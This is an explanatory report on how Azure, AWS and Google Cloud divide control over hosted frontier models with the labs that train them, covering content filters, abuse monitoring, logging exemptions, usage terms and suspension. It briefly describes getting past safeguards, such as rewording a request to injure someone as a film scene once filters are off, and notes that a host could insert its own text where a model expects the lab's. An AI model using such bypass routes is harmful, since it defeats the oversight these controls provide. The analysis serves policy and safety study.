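# Cloud providers' control over the frontier models they host

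## How a lab's model reaches customers through a cloud provider

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A handful of companies, known as labs, train these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab can sell access directly, through its own website or programming interface (API). Many businesses and public bodies get the same model through a cloud provider instead: Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS) or Google (Google Cloud). A model that customers reach this way is a hosted model.

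Customers take this route partly because they already have a contract, a sign-in system and audit logs with the cloud provider, and often a commitment to spend a certain sum there. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became available on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, in June 2026, AWS charged the same rates as OpenAI and counted the spending toward customers' existing commitments, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026).

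Selling a model through a cloud provider puts a second company between the lab and the people who use the model. Depending on the product, the provider may do little more than bill customers, or it may run the servers, set the filters, monitor for misuse, write the terms and decide which customers get exceptions. Its role affects who decides how the model behaves, who sees how people use it, and who can stop that use.

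### One request and five points of control

Suppose an insurer's application uses a hosted model to summarise claims letters. The application signs each request with the insurer's cloud credentials and sends it to an address that the cloud provider manages. The model, running in a data centre, produces a summary and returns it to the application. This process involves decisions at five points, some of them made long before the letter arrives.

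First, the lab trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. This training shapes what the model will and will not do. A refusal learned in training (a trained refusal) is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model and could, in principle, train it further. In ordinary hosting, the lab trains the model and the cloud provider serves it.

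A content filter is separate software that checks the insurer's letter before the model reads it and the model's summary before the insurer reads it, and it can block either one. Because the filter sits outside the weights, its operator can loosen or remove it without changing the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, which are models that flag risky traffic so that the system can block or reroute it. AWS (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without those classifiers and offered it only to a small group of customers, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. On Azure, customers can adjust how strict the filters are but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off.

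Filters judge one request at a time, while abuse monitoring uses logs to look for misuse across many requests. Google Cloud runs automated classifiers over its customers' traffic and may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. Authorised Google employees may then read the flagged prompts, ask the customer for an explanation and, in serious or repeated cases, suspend the account. Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from the logging by default and lets others apply for an exemption. Some customers of other services have zero data retention (ZDR), which means nobody stores their prompts and outputs after the request. Whichever company keeps the logs can see how customers use the model. If only the cloud provider keeps them, the lab relies on the provider for that information.

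Before the insurer sent its first letter, it also accepted a contract, and someone approved its access. The contract normally includes a usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do with the model. The lab and the cloud provider can each have one. If both do, the customer must follow both, and perhaps either company can cut off its access. Approving access involves deciding who may open an account, which models are available to all customers, and who gets an exception.

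Finally, someone decides when a new version replaces an old one, and someone can withdraw a model entirely. AWS's *GPT-5.5* lists the model's Bedrock launch date as 1 June 2026 and its end of life as no earlier than 1 June 2027, with a "legacy" period of at least six months. Customers can use this schedule to plan in ordinary times, but it doesn't specify who could withdraw the model in an emergency, or how fast.

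For any hosted model, one can ask who trained it, who controls the filter, who sees the logs, whose terms apply and who admits customers, and who can change or withdraw the model. The answers may not all be the same company.

### Three ways of dividing the work

The OpenAI models on Azure are the clearest case of a provider-controlled arrangement. Microsoft supplies them under the customer's ordinary Azure subscription terms and permits all uses consistent with its own Product Terms and Code of Conduct. It designates certain models as Limited Access Services and decides who is eligible for them. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft also runs the inference (using a trained model to produce answers), and the data stay inside Azure's boundary. OpenAI influences this arrangement through how it trains the model and through whatever terms it has agreed with Microsoft in a contract that the customer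 does not sign.

AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, but the customer also has a contract with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the servers, manages the rate limits and acts as the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. AWS does not pass customers' prompts to Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which collects the licence terms, lists AWS as the seller of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models, but Anthropic as the seller of Claude. A customer who uses Claude accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, including its Usage Policy and its list of supported countries. Under the August 2025 version of those terms, Anthropic may ask a customer to verify its identity and its use of the model. Anthropic may also suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, or end the contract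 without cause with 30 days' notice.

Anthropic can decide to suspend a Bedrock customer, but AWS probably has to carry out the suspension because it operates the service. In an earlier version of the Bedrock terms, Anthropic (2024) reserved the right to "require that AWS suspend" a customer. The 2025 terms, which are not specific to Bedrock, give Anthropic the power to suspend access without mentioning AWS's role. Anthropic also told customers in the 2024 terms that it could see usage data from AWS, such as the volume of use and notifications when someone submitted harmful content, but no prompts or outputs.

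Amazon sells Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic processes the prompts and applies its own retention policy, while AWS handles sign-in, access permissions and billing. The data may be stored entirely outside AWS, and inference may run on another company's cloud. New models appear on the same day as on Anthropic's own API, whereas Bedrock has its own release schedule. Requests pass through a gateway that obtains an identity token from AWS and forwards it to Anthropic, so AWS could presumably block a customer's access, but it could not change the service itself.

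The two Amazon routes serve the same models to the same kind of customer, who may choose between them for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need certain US government or health-data certifications, or that need AWS to be the sole data processor. A customer's compliance requirements can therefore determine how much of its model use the lab can see.

### Where the other offerings belong

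Microsoft Foundry offers Azure customers models from many developers, including Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the service in both cases, and only the location of the machines differs. With the Azure option, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available with both options; the more capable Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Model retirement dates follow Anthropic's schedule.

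Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator of the inference, the data processor and the provider of the service guarantee. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic is the seller too. Anthropic therefore runs Claude in Foundry, even on Microsoft's hardware. Microsoft could stop the service by switching off its machines, but it does not make the day-to-day decisions. A customer that buys GPT and Claude through one Azure account gets nearly opposite divisions of control, because Microsoft operates GPT and Anthropic operates Claude. An engineer quoted by InfoQ expects German companies to approve the OpenAI models much more easily because Microsoft operates them.

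Google also has two offerings for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes one in which Google operates the models as part of its Agent Platform, long known as Vertex AI. Google sends the invoices, manages the quotas, governs data handling and sets the retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic marks Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated in its list for Foundry but not in its list for Google, so the dates seem to differ in practice, unless Anthropic updated the two lists at different times.

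Anthropic's commercial terms still govern the use of Claude in the Google-managed offering, and Google Cloud says that its abuse monitoring serves to enforce them, so the arrangement is shared. It differs from Bedrock in what the lab may see, because customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* also describes an Anthropic-managed offering, which is lab-run. Its customers use the same Claude API as Anthropic's direct customers, and only billing and access go through Google.

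OpenAI's models on Bedrock are harder to classify. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that they became generally available there a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft. The models run on Bedrock's own inference engine, and AWS does not share prompts and responses with the labs, according to ChannelLife Australia. This makes AWS the operator, but it is less certain whose rules apply. AWS's collection of licence terms lists AWS as the seller of OpenAI's models, but the entry covers only the gpt-oss family, whose weights anyone can download, and binds customers to OpenAI's licence and usage policy for those models. GPT-5.5 has a separate licence link. The arrangement is shared if that licence includes OpenAI's usage rules, and otherwise resembles Azure's.

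| Offering | Who runs the model | Whose terms apply | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Provider-controlled |
| GPT-5.5 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's; OpenAI's role uncertain | Provider-controlled or shared |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's and Anthropic's | Shared |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform, Google managed | Google | Google's and Anthropic's | Shared |
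| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Anthropic's, with billing and access through Google | Lab-run |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's, plus the AWS customer agreement | Lab-run |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, both options | Anthropic | Azure Marketplace terms, with Anthropic as seller | Lab-run |

### Whom the model should obey

Much AI safety work aims to make models reliably do what their controllers intend. Success would not settle who those controllers are, and it would give them more power because their instructions would meet less resistance. Anthropic raises this point in its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. People who have seized power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, and obedient AI could make that cooperation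 unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks.

The constitution also ranks Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions it should give weight to. Anthropic comes first because it trains Claude and is ultimately responsible for it. Next come operators, the companies and individuals who build on Claude through the API. They usually do this by writing a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes the conversation. Users come last. The order is not strict, since users keep some protections that operators cannot remove, and Claude may decline a seriously unethical request from anyone. Whether a party counts as an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of organisation it is.

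OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions to its models by level of authority. OpenAI's root-level rules override everything else. Its system-level instructions rank second, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines, which are defaults that context can override.

Neither ranking includes cloud hosts. Running the servers doesn't give Amazon authority to instruct Claude, or Microsoft authority to instruct GPT. By the logic of the constitution's roles, a host that wrote a system prompt would count as an operator, with an operator's limited authority.

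Both rankings give the lab only limited protection, because they govern how a model weighs the messages it receives, and most of a host's powers don't depend on those messages. The model takes no part in a decision to loosen a filter, keep a log, admit a customer or switch off a server. The rankings also depend on who wrote each message, and a hosted model has to rely on the host for that information. The company that runs the inference assembles the text the model receives, so it would be technically able to insert its own words where the model expects the lab's.

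The lab also depends on the cloud provider. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or pause it, but on Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, a pause that Anthropic orders takes effect only when AWS or Google carries it out.

### What the cloud layer might do to the lab's authority

One view is that the cloud provider's control weakens the lab's safety rules. The provider earns money from usage and has long-standing customers, including governments and large companies that expect it to accommodate them. If it can switch off a filter, admit a customer the lab would turn away, or keep logs the lab never reads, then the lab's published policy holds only for customers who buy directly from the lab. This concern is strongest for Azure, where Microsoft controls the filter, the logs and the terms. But the refusals trained into the model remain when a provider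 hosts it, and the provider's own reputation and legal exposure could make it stricter than the lab. Establishing the claim would take a case in which a provider allowed what the lab forbade, or in which misuse continued because the lab could not see it.

The same division of powers can look like a healthy check on the lab. A lab that cannot read its customers' traffic cannot exploit it, and a second company watching for abuse may catch what the first one misses. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue along these lines that companies supplying computing power should serve as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records that give policymakers visibility, verify what their customers are doing, and enforce rules against violators. Much of this would not require reading anyone's data. Heim and colleagues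 argue that a provider can use information it largely has already to estimate how much computation a job has used and whether the job is a large training run or inference.

It is unclear how far the argument applies to hosted models. Heim and colleagues consider a provider with legal duties, acting for a regulator, and are chiefly concerned with developers who rent computing power. Their main example of the law moving in this direction was a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. When AWS and Google host Claude, they act mainly under contracts with Anthropic and with their own customers. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each profits when the lab it is supposed to check sells more. Evidence of a real check would be a case in which a provider stopped, delayed or exposed something the lab wanted to do.

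In several of the documents, the cloud provider carries out the lab's decisions, though Google also makes some of its own. Google's monitoring enforces Anthropic's terms, and its customers share Fable 5 data with Anthropic because Anthropic requires it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock limits human review to models whose lab requires it, and Anthropic decides which Claude customers qualify for zero data retention. But Google also applies its own usage policies, sets its own retirement dates and can suspend a customer from its whole cloud, all without needing Anthropic's consent.

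The three accounts are usually hard to tell apart, because the lab and the provider mostly want the same thing and either could be following the other. The differences become clearer when the two companies disagree or a government gives orders to one of them. Even then, which company has control may depend on the stage of the request. For example, a provider might withdraw a model as soon as the lab asks, but still decide who can read the logs.

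## Microsoft's approvals for turning off filters and monitoring on Azure

Microsoft runs a content filter, which it now calls Guardrails, and abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filter or to stop Microsoft from storing their prompts for human review. Microsoft calls these exceptions "modified Guardrails" and "modified abuse monitoring", and each has its own application form.

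Microsoft developed both safeguards itself, so an exception removes some of its own protection and leaves OpenAI's training in place.

### How the filter rates a message

The filter consists of classification models that run alongside GPT. They check text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and give each a separate severity rating of safe, low, medium or high.

Microsoft publishes definitions of these levels. In the violence category, text about hunting is normally rated safe, and a violent scene in a novel is rated low if it doesn't glorify the violence. Medium covers graphic descriptions, threats and requests for instructions on how to hurt someone. It also covers historical references to genocide, even when the writer doesn't endorse it, so a historian can get the same rating as someone asking how to hurt a person. High covers terrorist propaganda and plans for attacks.

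A threshold determines which ratings the filter blocks. Microsoft sets it to medium by default for all four categories, in both prompts and outputs, so the filter blocks text rated medium or high and allows text rated safe or low.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, an application receives an error when the filter blocks its prompt. If the filter blocks the model's answer instead, the application usually receives an empty response with a label giving the reason. If the application shows answers word by word as the model writes them, users may read part of a harmful answer before the filter stops the rest.

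Customers can adjust the filters for prompts and outputs separately. A company that moderates social media, for example, might allow violent posts in prompts so that the model can classify them, but keep the default filter on its outputs.

If the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without filtering and adds an error message to the result, which the customer's application has to check for. Microsoft trained and tested the filter's text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and warns that they may perform differently in others.

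### What every customer may change

Any customer can choose a threshold of low, medium or high for each category. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes blocking everything rated low or higher as the strictest setting. The loosest setting available without approval blocks only text rated high. Customers need approval to turn off a category or to use "annotate only", in which the classifiers rate the text and return the ratings to the application but Azure blocks nothing.

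Microsoft lets customers replace the controls for the four harm categories with looser ones, but only approved customers can delete them. The current version of the Azure portal enforces this limit. In May 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* already listed the same thresholds and required approval to go beyond them. Google also lets customers adjust the filters on Gemini, but it both develops and hosts that model.

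In its overview of Guardrails, Microsoft describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive and "high" as the most restrictive. These descriptions seem to be reversed, because "low" blocks the most text and "high" blocks only the most severe. An administrator who followed them could loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

Customers have more freedom with the other classifiers. One detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. It is on by default, but any customer can turn it off without approval. Customers can also turn off the classifiers for copyrighted text and code, although they may lose Microsoft's copyright protection if they do. A classifier for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default.

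The settings can also differ within one customer's account. An application can specify a filter configuration for a single request, which overrides the one the customer assigned to the model. An agent (a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks) can have its own Guardrails, which completely replace the model's. In Microsoft's example, an agent's Guardrails check users' messages and the final answer for violence but don't check what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns.

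### One prompt under three settings

Suppose a company runs a public chat assistant on GPT through Azure, and a user asks how to injure a neighbour without getting caught. Microsoft defines a request for instructions on violence against an individual as medium severity. Assume the classifier rates this one correctly.

With the default setting, the filter blocks the prompt. The application receives an error, and the user sees whatever message the company has written for it. The model is still trained to refuse, but this has no effect because the filter has already stopped the request.

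Now suppose the company has raised the violence threshold to high for both prompts and outputs because its customers often discuss crime novels. It did not need approval to do this. The prompt passes the filter and reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to decline such requests. If the training works, the model refuses, and the output filter would probably rate the refusal as safe.

Finally, if Microsoft has let the company turn the filter off, no filter blocks the prompt or the answer. The model receives the same prompt as before, and its training should again lead it to refuse.

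| Filter setting | Approval needed | What happens to the prompt | Trained refusal | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (medium) | No | The filter blocks it | Present but not needed | An error |
| Looser threshold (high) | No | It reaches the model | Present | The model refuses |
| Filter off | Yes | It reaches the model | Present | The model refuses |

The model's trained refusal remains in all three cases because Azure customers run what Microsoft calls "the same models as OpenAI". Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, so turning off the filter matters most when the model fails to refuse. For example, the user might reword the request as a scene in a film script and get a useful answer. If the customer had loosened the filter only for prompts, the output filter could still catch that answer at its medium setting. With the filter off, nothing outside the model would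 block it.

The looser settings can also let the company's model answer legitimate requests that the default would block. If a museum asks the model to summarise a genocide survivor's testimony, the filter may also rate that prompt as medium and block it by default. With either of the other settings, the prompt reaches the model, which can consider the request's purpose and should write the summary. A higher threshold is enough here, so the museum doesn't need an exception from Microsoft.

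In the example, the company uses the model as OpenAI trained it. Azure customers can also fine-tune some models, or train them further on their own examples, which could make them less likely to refuse. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses and records only whether each one is fit to deploy.

### How Microsoft monitors for abuse

Abuse monitoring starts with classifiers that look for harmful content in prompts and outputs. A second program looks for patterns in a customer's use. Microsoft says it considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise a customer's score.

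When the monitoring system flags something, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample. If that model's confidence is too low, or the model isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the text. The employee needs a manager's approval for each period of access and must use a secured computer. For models that customers run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there.

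If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening. Microsoft can then suspend or end the customer's access. Microsoft has also enforced its rules in court, suing a group of people in December 2024 over their use of stolen credentials to access Azure OpenAI.

It has become less clear how much text Microsoft keeps for this purpose. In 2023, it stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days unless a customer had approval to turn monitoring off, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023). Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that this statement was on Microsoft's privacy page in September 2024 but had since disappeared. Microsoft may have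 removed it in November 2024, when it added AI review to the page. The page now says that the automated review stores nothing and that a separate data store holds prompts and outputs for human reviewers. Reviewers can open only what the system has flagged, but the page doesn't specify whether the store also holds unflagged text, or for how long.

Modified abuse monitoring ends this storage and the human review, but Microsoft may still use AI models to check prompts and outputs as they pass through. If these checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. Customers can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" attribute in their Azure settings is "false".

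Modified abuse monitoring is the closest option to zero data retention for these models, but it only covers data Microsoft stores to look for abuse. Some features store conversations for other reasons. For example, the Responses API keeps a message history so the model can continue a conversation. That history stays in the customer's own part of Azure, and the customer can delete it.

A customer can have one exception without the other. If only the filter is off, Microsoft can still store prompts, and its employees can still read flagged ones. If only the monitoring is modified, the filter still blocks harmful text. A customer with both exceptions relies on the model's trained refusals and any automated review Microsoft chooses to run. If misuse gets past both, Microsoft will have no stored prompts to investigate.

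### Who may apply and who decides

To apply for either exception, customers must have a Microsoft account team, which makes them "managed" customers, or belong to an eligible programme. They must also meet further requirements that Microsoft doesn't list in its public rules. Microsoft says in its instructions for the older version of the portal that customers can't currently become managed. A small clinic without an account team may therefore be unable to apply, even with good reasons, unless it qualifies through a programme. Customers on Azure's separate government cloud have their own form for modified Guardrails.

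*Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, an earlier version of Microsoft's policy, required every customer to register before using the service and state what it would use the models for. Microsoft granted access at its "sole discretion" and set extra limits on use with modified filters and monitoring. It has since opened most models to all Azure customers, but they must still apply for exceptions to filtering and monitoring.

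Microsoft also says that some advanced models "may have more stringent criteria" for turning off abuse monitoring, but it doesn't name the models or the criteria. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest frontier model, would be an obvious candidate. Microsoft first offered it on 3 September 2026 through a limited-access programme, which restricted who could use it. By 14 September, when Microsoft last revised its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it had made the model generally available. Customers can't tell from the announcement whether Astra has stricter criteria for turning off monitoring.

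OpenAI has no stated role in approving exceptions. Microsoft sets the eligibility criteria and receives the applications, and its own employees do the human review that an exception would end. By contrast, labs run their own vetting for cybersecurity and biology users. OpenAI also can't use Azure's logs to check what an approved customer does, because Microsoft doesn't make prompts or outputs available to it.

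OpenAI might have asked for the stricter criteria on advanced models in its contracts with Microsoft, but Microsoft could equally have introduced them on its own. Microsoft's public rules for the scheme don't mention any condition set by OpenAI, so on the published evidence the decision is Microsoft's.

Microsoft does not appear to publish how many customers apply, how many it approves or why it rejects the others. In one of the few public accounts of a decision, a customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had rejected a request to remove them completely (nonplasmic, 2025, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*). A volunteer moderator suggested applying again with more detail about the intended use. The post shows that Microsoft rejects some applications, but not how strict it usually is. The customer didn't describe the application's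 purpose or say whether a looser threshold had failed.

### Models outside the scheme

The scheme covers models "sold by Azure", which include OpenAI's models and some from other developers. It does not cover Claude, because Anthropic sells and operates it. A company with Microsoft's approval to turn off the filter on GPT could not use that approval to change Anthropic's safeguards on Claude.

Some of the models that Microsoft does sell also lack the filter. Microsoft exempts audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. The exemption probably doesn't cover every audio model, since Microsoft publishes default filter settings for some of them.

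For other models in the catalogue that customers reach through a pay-per-use service, Microsoft sets default filters to a medium threshold for text models and a stricter, low threshold for image models. But filtering is not available for certain types of model in that service. Similarly, the Guardrails for agents work only on agents that customers build with Microsoft's own agent service, not on other agents they have registered in the same control panel.

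### Whether the exceptions are justified

Customers have good reasons to want exceptions, because the filter can block legitimate work. A moderation company has to read calls for violence against ethnic groups, which Microsoft defines as high severity. A lawyer in a child-abuse case has to work with files that refer to sexual abuse of children, and Microsoft also defines any explicit or potential reference to underage sex as high severity. A poisons service for doctors may need to discuss doses that could kill a patient, which the filter could misclassify as advice on suicide.

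Even the loosest threshold blocks text rated high, so loosening it would not help with any of these. The case for approvals is therefore stronger than if the filter hindered only museums and crime writers, who can solve most of their problems themselves. The reasons for modified monitoring are different. Hospitals and law firms may have no right to let Microsoft's employees read their patients' or clients' information, even if the filter never blocks anything they send.

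One objection is that the filter is most useful when the model's trained refusal fails, which nobody can predict. An exception also applies to a company's application, but its users write the prompts. A hospital can train its doctors and discipline them for misuse, but a company with a public chatbot knows much less about its users, and turning off the filter removes the protection for all of them. Approvals are easier to defend when the customer knows its users and the tool has a narrow purpose.

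Annotate-only mode could address some of these concerns. A moderation company would receive a rating for every post and could use these to block harmful answers itself or to find employees who were misusing the tool. This mode would protect less than Microsoft's own blocking, because the customer could ignore the ratings, but more than turning off detection. Microsoft offers it to approved customers but doesn't say whether it ever requires them to use it instead of turning the filter off.

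How Microsoft chooses who may apply is harder to defend. Microsoft knows the customers that have an account team, which could make vetting more reliable. But these customers also tend to spend a lot with Microsoft, which gives it a financial reason to approve them. Without figures on approvals or later misuse, outsiders can't tell which consideration matters more.

For the most capable models, exceptions to monitoring may pose a greater risk than exceptions to filtering. The filter's four main categories do not include hacking, so turning them off would change little for a customer who wanted help with a cyberattack. Monitoring can cover more, because Microsoft uses it to enforce its whole code of conduct. *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI addresses cyber risks on its own platform by training its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and using classifiers to send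 suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

A copy of the model on Azure would keep the trained refusals, but Microsoft says the models it hosts do not interact with OpenAI's services, so Microsoft would have to run any equivalent of OpenAI's classifiers itself. If it also stopped storing a customer's prompts, neither company would have a record from which to reconstruct an attack. This may be why Microsoft applies its stricter criteria for advanced models to abuse monitoring and not to the filter.

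## Google as both developer and host

Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models, and Google Cloud sells them on its Agent Platform alongside Claude and other labs' models. Google therefore sets the rules for Gemini without answering to an outside lab. It gives customers more freedom over the filters than Microsoft does on Azure, where Microsoft controls the filters on models that OpenAI trained. If exceptions were possible because separate companies train and host the models, one would expect Google to filter more strictly than Microsoft.

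### What a Gemini customer can adjust

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes four categories that a customer can adjust separately: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, the filter gives Gemini's answer two scores between 0 and 1. The probability score reflects how likely the answer is to be harmful in that way, and the severity score reflects how bad the harm would be. Google converts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high.

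The customer can block answers rated low or above, medium or above, or only high. By default, API requests use both the probability and severity scores, and either can trigger a block. The web console uses only the probability score, so the same choice can have different effects. For example, if Gemini writes an answer that is unlikely to be dangerous but would be very harmful if it were, the API's "block only high" setting blocks it because of its severity score. The equivalent console setting, "Block few", lets it through.

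Customers can also turn the filter off, so that it blocks nothing and returns no scores. It is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to its separate API for developers, attributes the same default there to "the model's inherent safety". One of Google's code examples still labels "medium and above" as the default, so earlier Gemini models seem to have had a stricter default on Google Cloud.

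Another setting blocks nothing but still returns the scores, which customers can use to apply their own rules. Google doesn't make this setting available to everyone, so a customer may need permission to stop the blocking and keep the scores, but not to turn the filter off. Google doesn't explain this restriction, which is odd because a customer with the scores can catch more misuse than a customer without them. Microsoft requires approval for either change.

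The adjustable filters check Gemini's answers but not the prompts, according to Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*. Customers who want to screen prompts can pay for Model Armor, a separate service that looks for jailbreaks and malicious content, or use a second Gemini model as a filter. Azure checks prompts and looks for jailbreaks by default.

If someone asks Gemini how to injure a neighbour without getting caught, the default settings let the prompt reach the model. Gemini's training should lead it to refuse. If the training fails, no adjustable filter stops the answer.

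### The filters that stay on

Customers cannot turn off Gemini's filters for child sexual abuse material or sensitive personal information. Google also blocks prompts that contain prohibited material, usually child sexual abuse material. A separate check for copied text can stop Gemini partway through an answer.

Google's service terms make customers solely responsible for any decision to change or not use the safety filters. A customer that disables a filter may also lose Google's protection against copyright claims over the resulting text, much as Azure customers can.

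The terms also prohibit some uses that the filters wouldn't catch. Customers may not build Gemini into a service that under-18s are likely to use, or use it for clinical purposes. A poisons service for doctors could turn off Gemini's filter without asking anyone, while it might need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filter on GPT. But Google's terms would probably forbid the service from using Gemini for advice on treating patients.

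### Which customers Google exempts from logging

In October 2024, Google added a clause to its standard terms that covers its logging of suspicious prompts. Google doesn't encrypt these logs with customer-controlled keys, so a customer can't make them unreadable by withdrawing its key.

The automatic exemption for customers with a Master Agreement mainly benefits larger organisations, which typically sign one instead of accepting Google's standard online terms. It is unclear whether Google still runs its classifiers on exempt customers' traffic.

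Google has narrowed the exemption over time. In 2025, Google Cloud also exempted customers who paid by invoice and let everyone else apply through a form. By August 2026, it no longer listed the exemption for invoiced customers but still offered the form. The current rules don't mention the form either. Google may still grant exemptions privately, but a small company on the standard terms has no published way to request one. This matters for zero data retention because Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* lists prompt logging among the areas where a customer must act to achieve it.

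Google has separate rules for what it calls "Google Frontier Models". The only model it lists in this category is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its newest frontier model whose name suggests looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days and use automated tools to look for patterns in them. The logs stay inside the customer's cloud environment.

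Even with this model, customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review. Google says their logs therefore meet its zero-retention standards, although it may keep the text for 30 days. For customers on the standard terms, Google employees may read prompts that the classifiers flag. The other versions of Argon are not on the list, so they seem to fall under Google's ordinary rules.

### Claude on the same platform

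Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies when a company buys Claude from Google, because Google classifies other companies' models in its service terms as "Separate Offerings", which come with their own conditions. Google disclaims all liability for the use of those models.

For the most capable Claude models, customers must also accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. It allows Google to check for breaches of its own acceptable use policy, its list of prohibited AI uses and any other contract terms. A Fable 5 customer must therefore follow both Anthropic's and Google's rules.

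Gemini's filter settings do not appear to apply to Claude. Google describes them as settings for Gemini, and it documents only one filter of its own for Claude, which is much narrower. According to Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this filter checks images that customers send for suspected child sexual abuse material, but doesn't check text or Claude's answers. Anthropic supplies its own filters with the models, and Google offers no setting for changing them. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic, not Google, approves customers who want fewer cybersecurity restrictions on Claude.

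Who monitors for abuse depends on the model. Google applies its stricter "Advanced AI" rules to every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and to recent Opus and Sonnet models when customers use them under Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Under these rules, Google logs all prompts and responses, whether or not a classifier flags them. Both Google and Anthropic run automated tools on the logs, and Google employees may read flagged prompts. In August 2026, Google Cloud had named only itself as running these tools.

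Google says it keeps the logs for up to 30 days, but its addendum allows up to 60. The addendum also overrides the customer's earlier storage choices, and Google lists no exemption for customers with a Master Agreement. Each project needs its own consent, so a company could limit Fable 5 to one project and keep its existing arrangements elsewhere. Anthropic has its own reasons for requiring retention, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day period on every cloud.

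Monitoring of other Claude models is less clear. Google says its systems enforce Anthropic's terms, but the heading above its description of ordinary monitoring mentions only Google's models. Google may run the same classifiers on ordinary Claude traffic, or it may rely on the filters Anthropic supplies.

The "Advanced AI" rules also cover four families of OpenAI models on Google's platform: Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google says some labs offer zero data retention for specific models, and that a project is exempt from the addendum if the lab approves it for zero retention. If OpenAI is one of these labs, it can decide who gets an exemption on Google Cloud, while Microsoft makes a similar decision on Azure.

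### A Gemini customer and an Azure customer

| | Gemini on Google Cloud (ordinary models) | OpenAI models on Azure | Claude Fable 5 on Google's Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable harm filter | Off by default | Blocks medium and high by default | None documented by Google |
| Approval to turn it off | Not needed | Microsoft | Not applicable |
| Text stored for abuse monitoring | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Prompts and outputs; period unclear | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days |
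| Exemption from that storage | Automatic with a Master Agreement | Microsoft's approval | The lab's approval, if offered |

Gemini customers of any size have more freedom over the harm filters than Azure customers do. Large Gemini customers also have more freedom over monitoring, because their contracts give them an exemption that Azure customers would have to apply for. For small customers, the difference in monitoring is minor, because Google publishes no way for them to apply for an exemption and Microsoft mostly limits applications to customers with an account team.

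Azure's default protects a customer who never looks at the settings better than Google's does. Azure filters both prompts and answers for GPT by default, whereas Google relies only on its fixed filters and Gemini's training.

### Whether demand explains loose filtering

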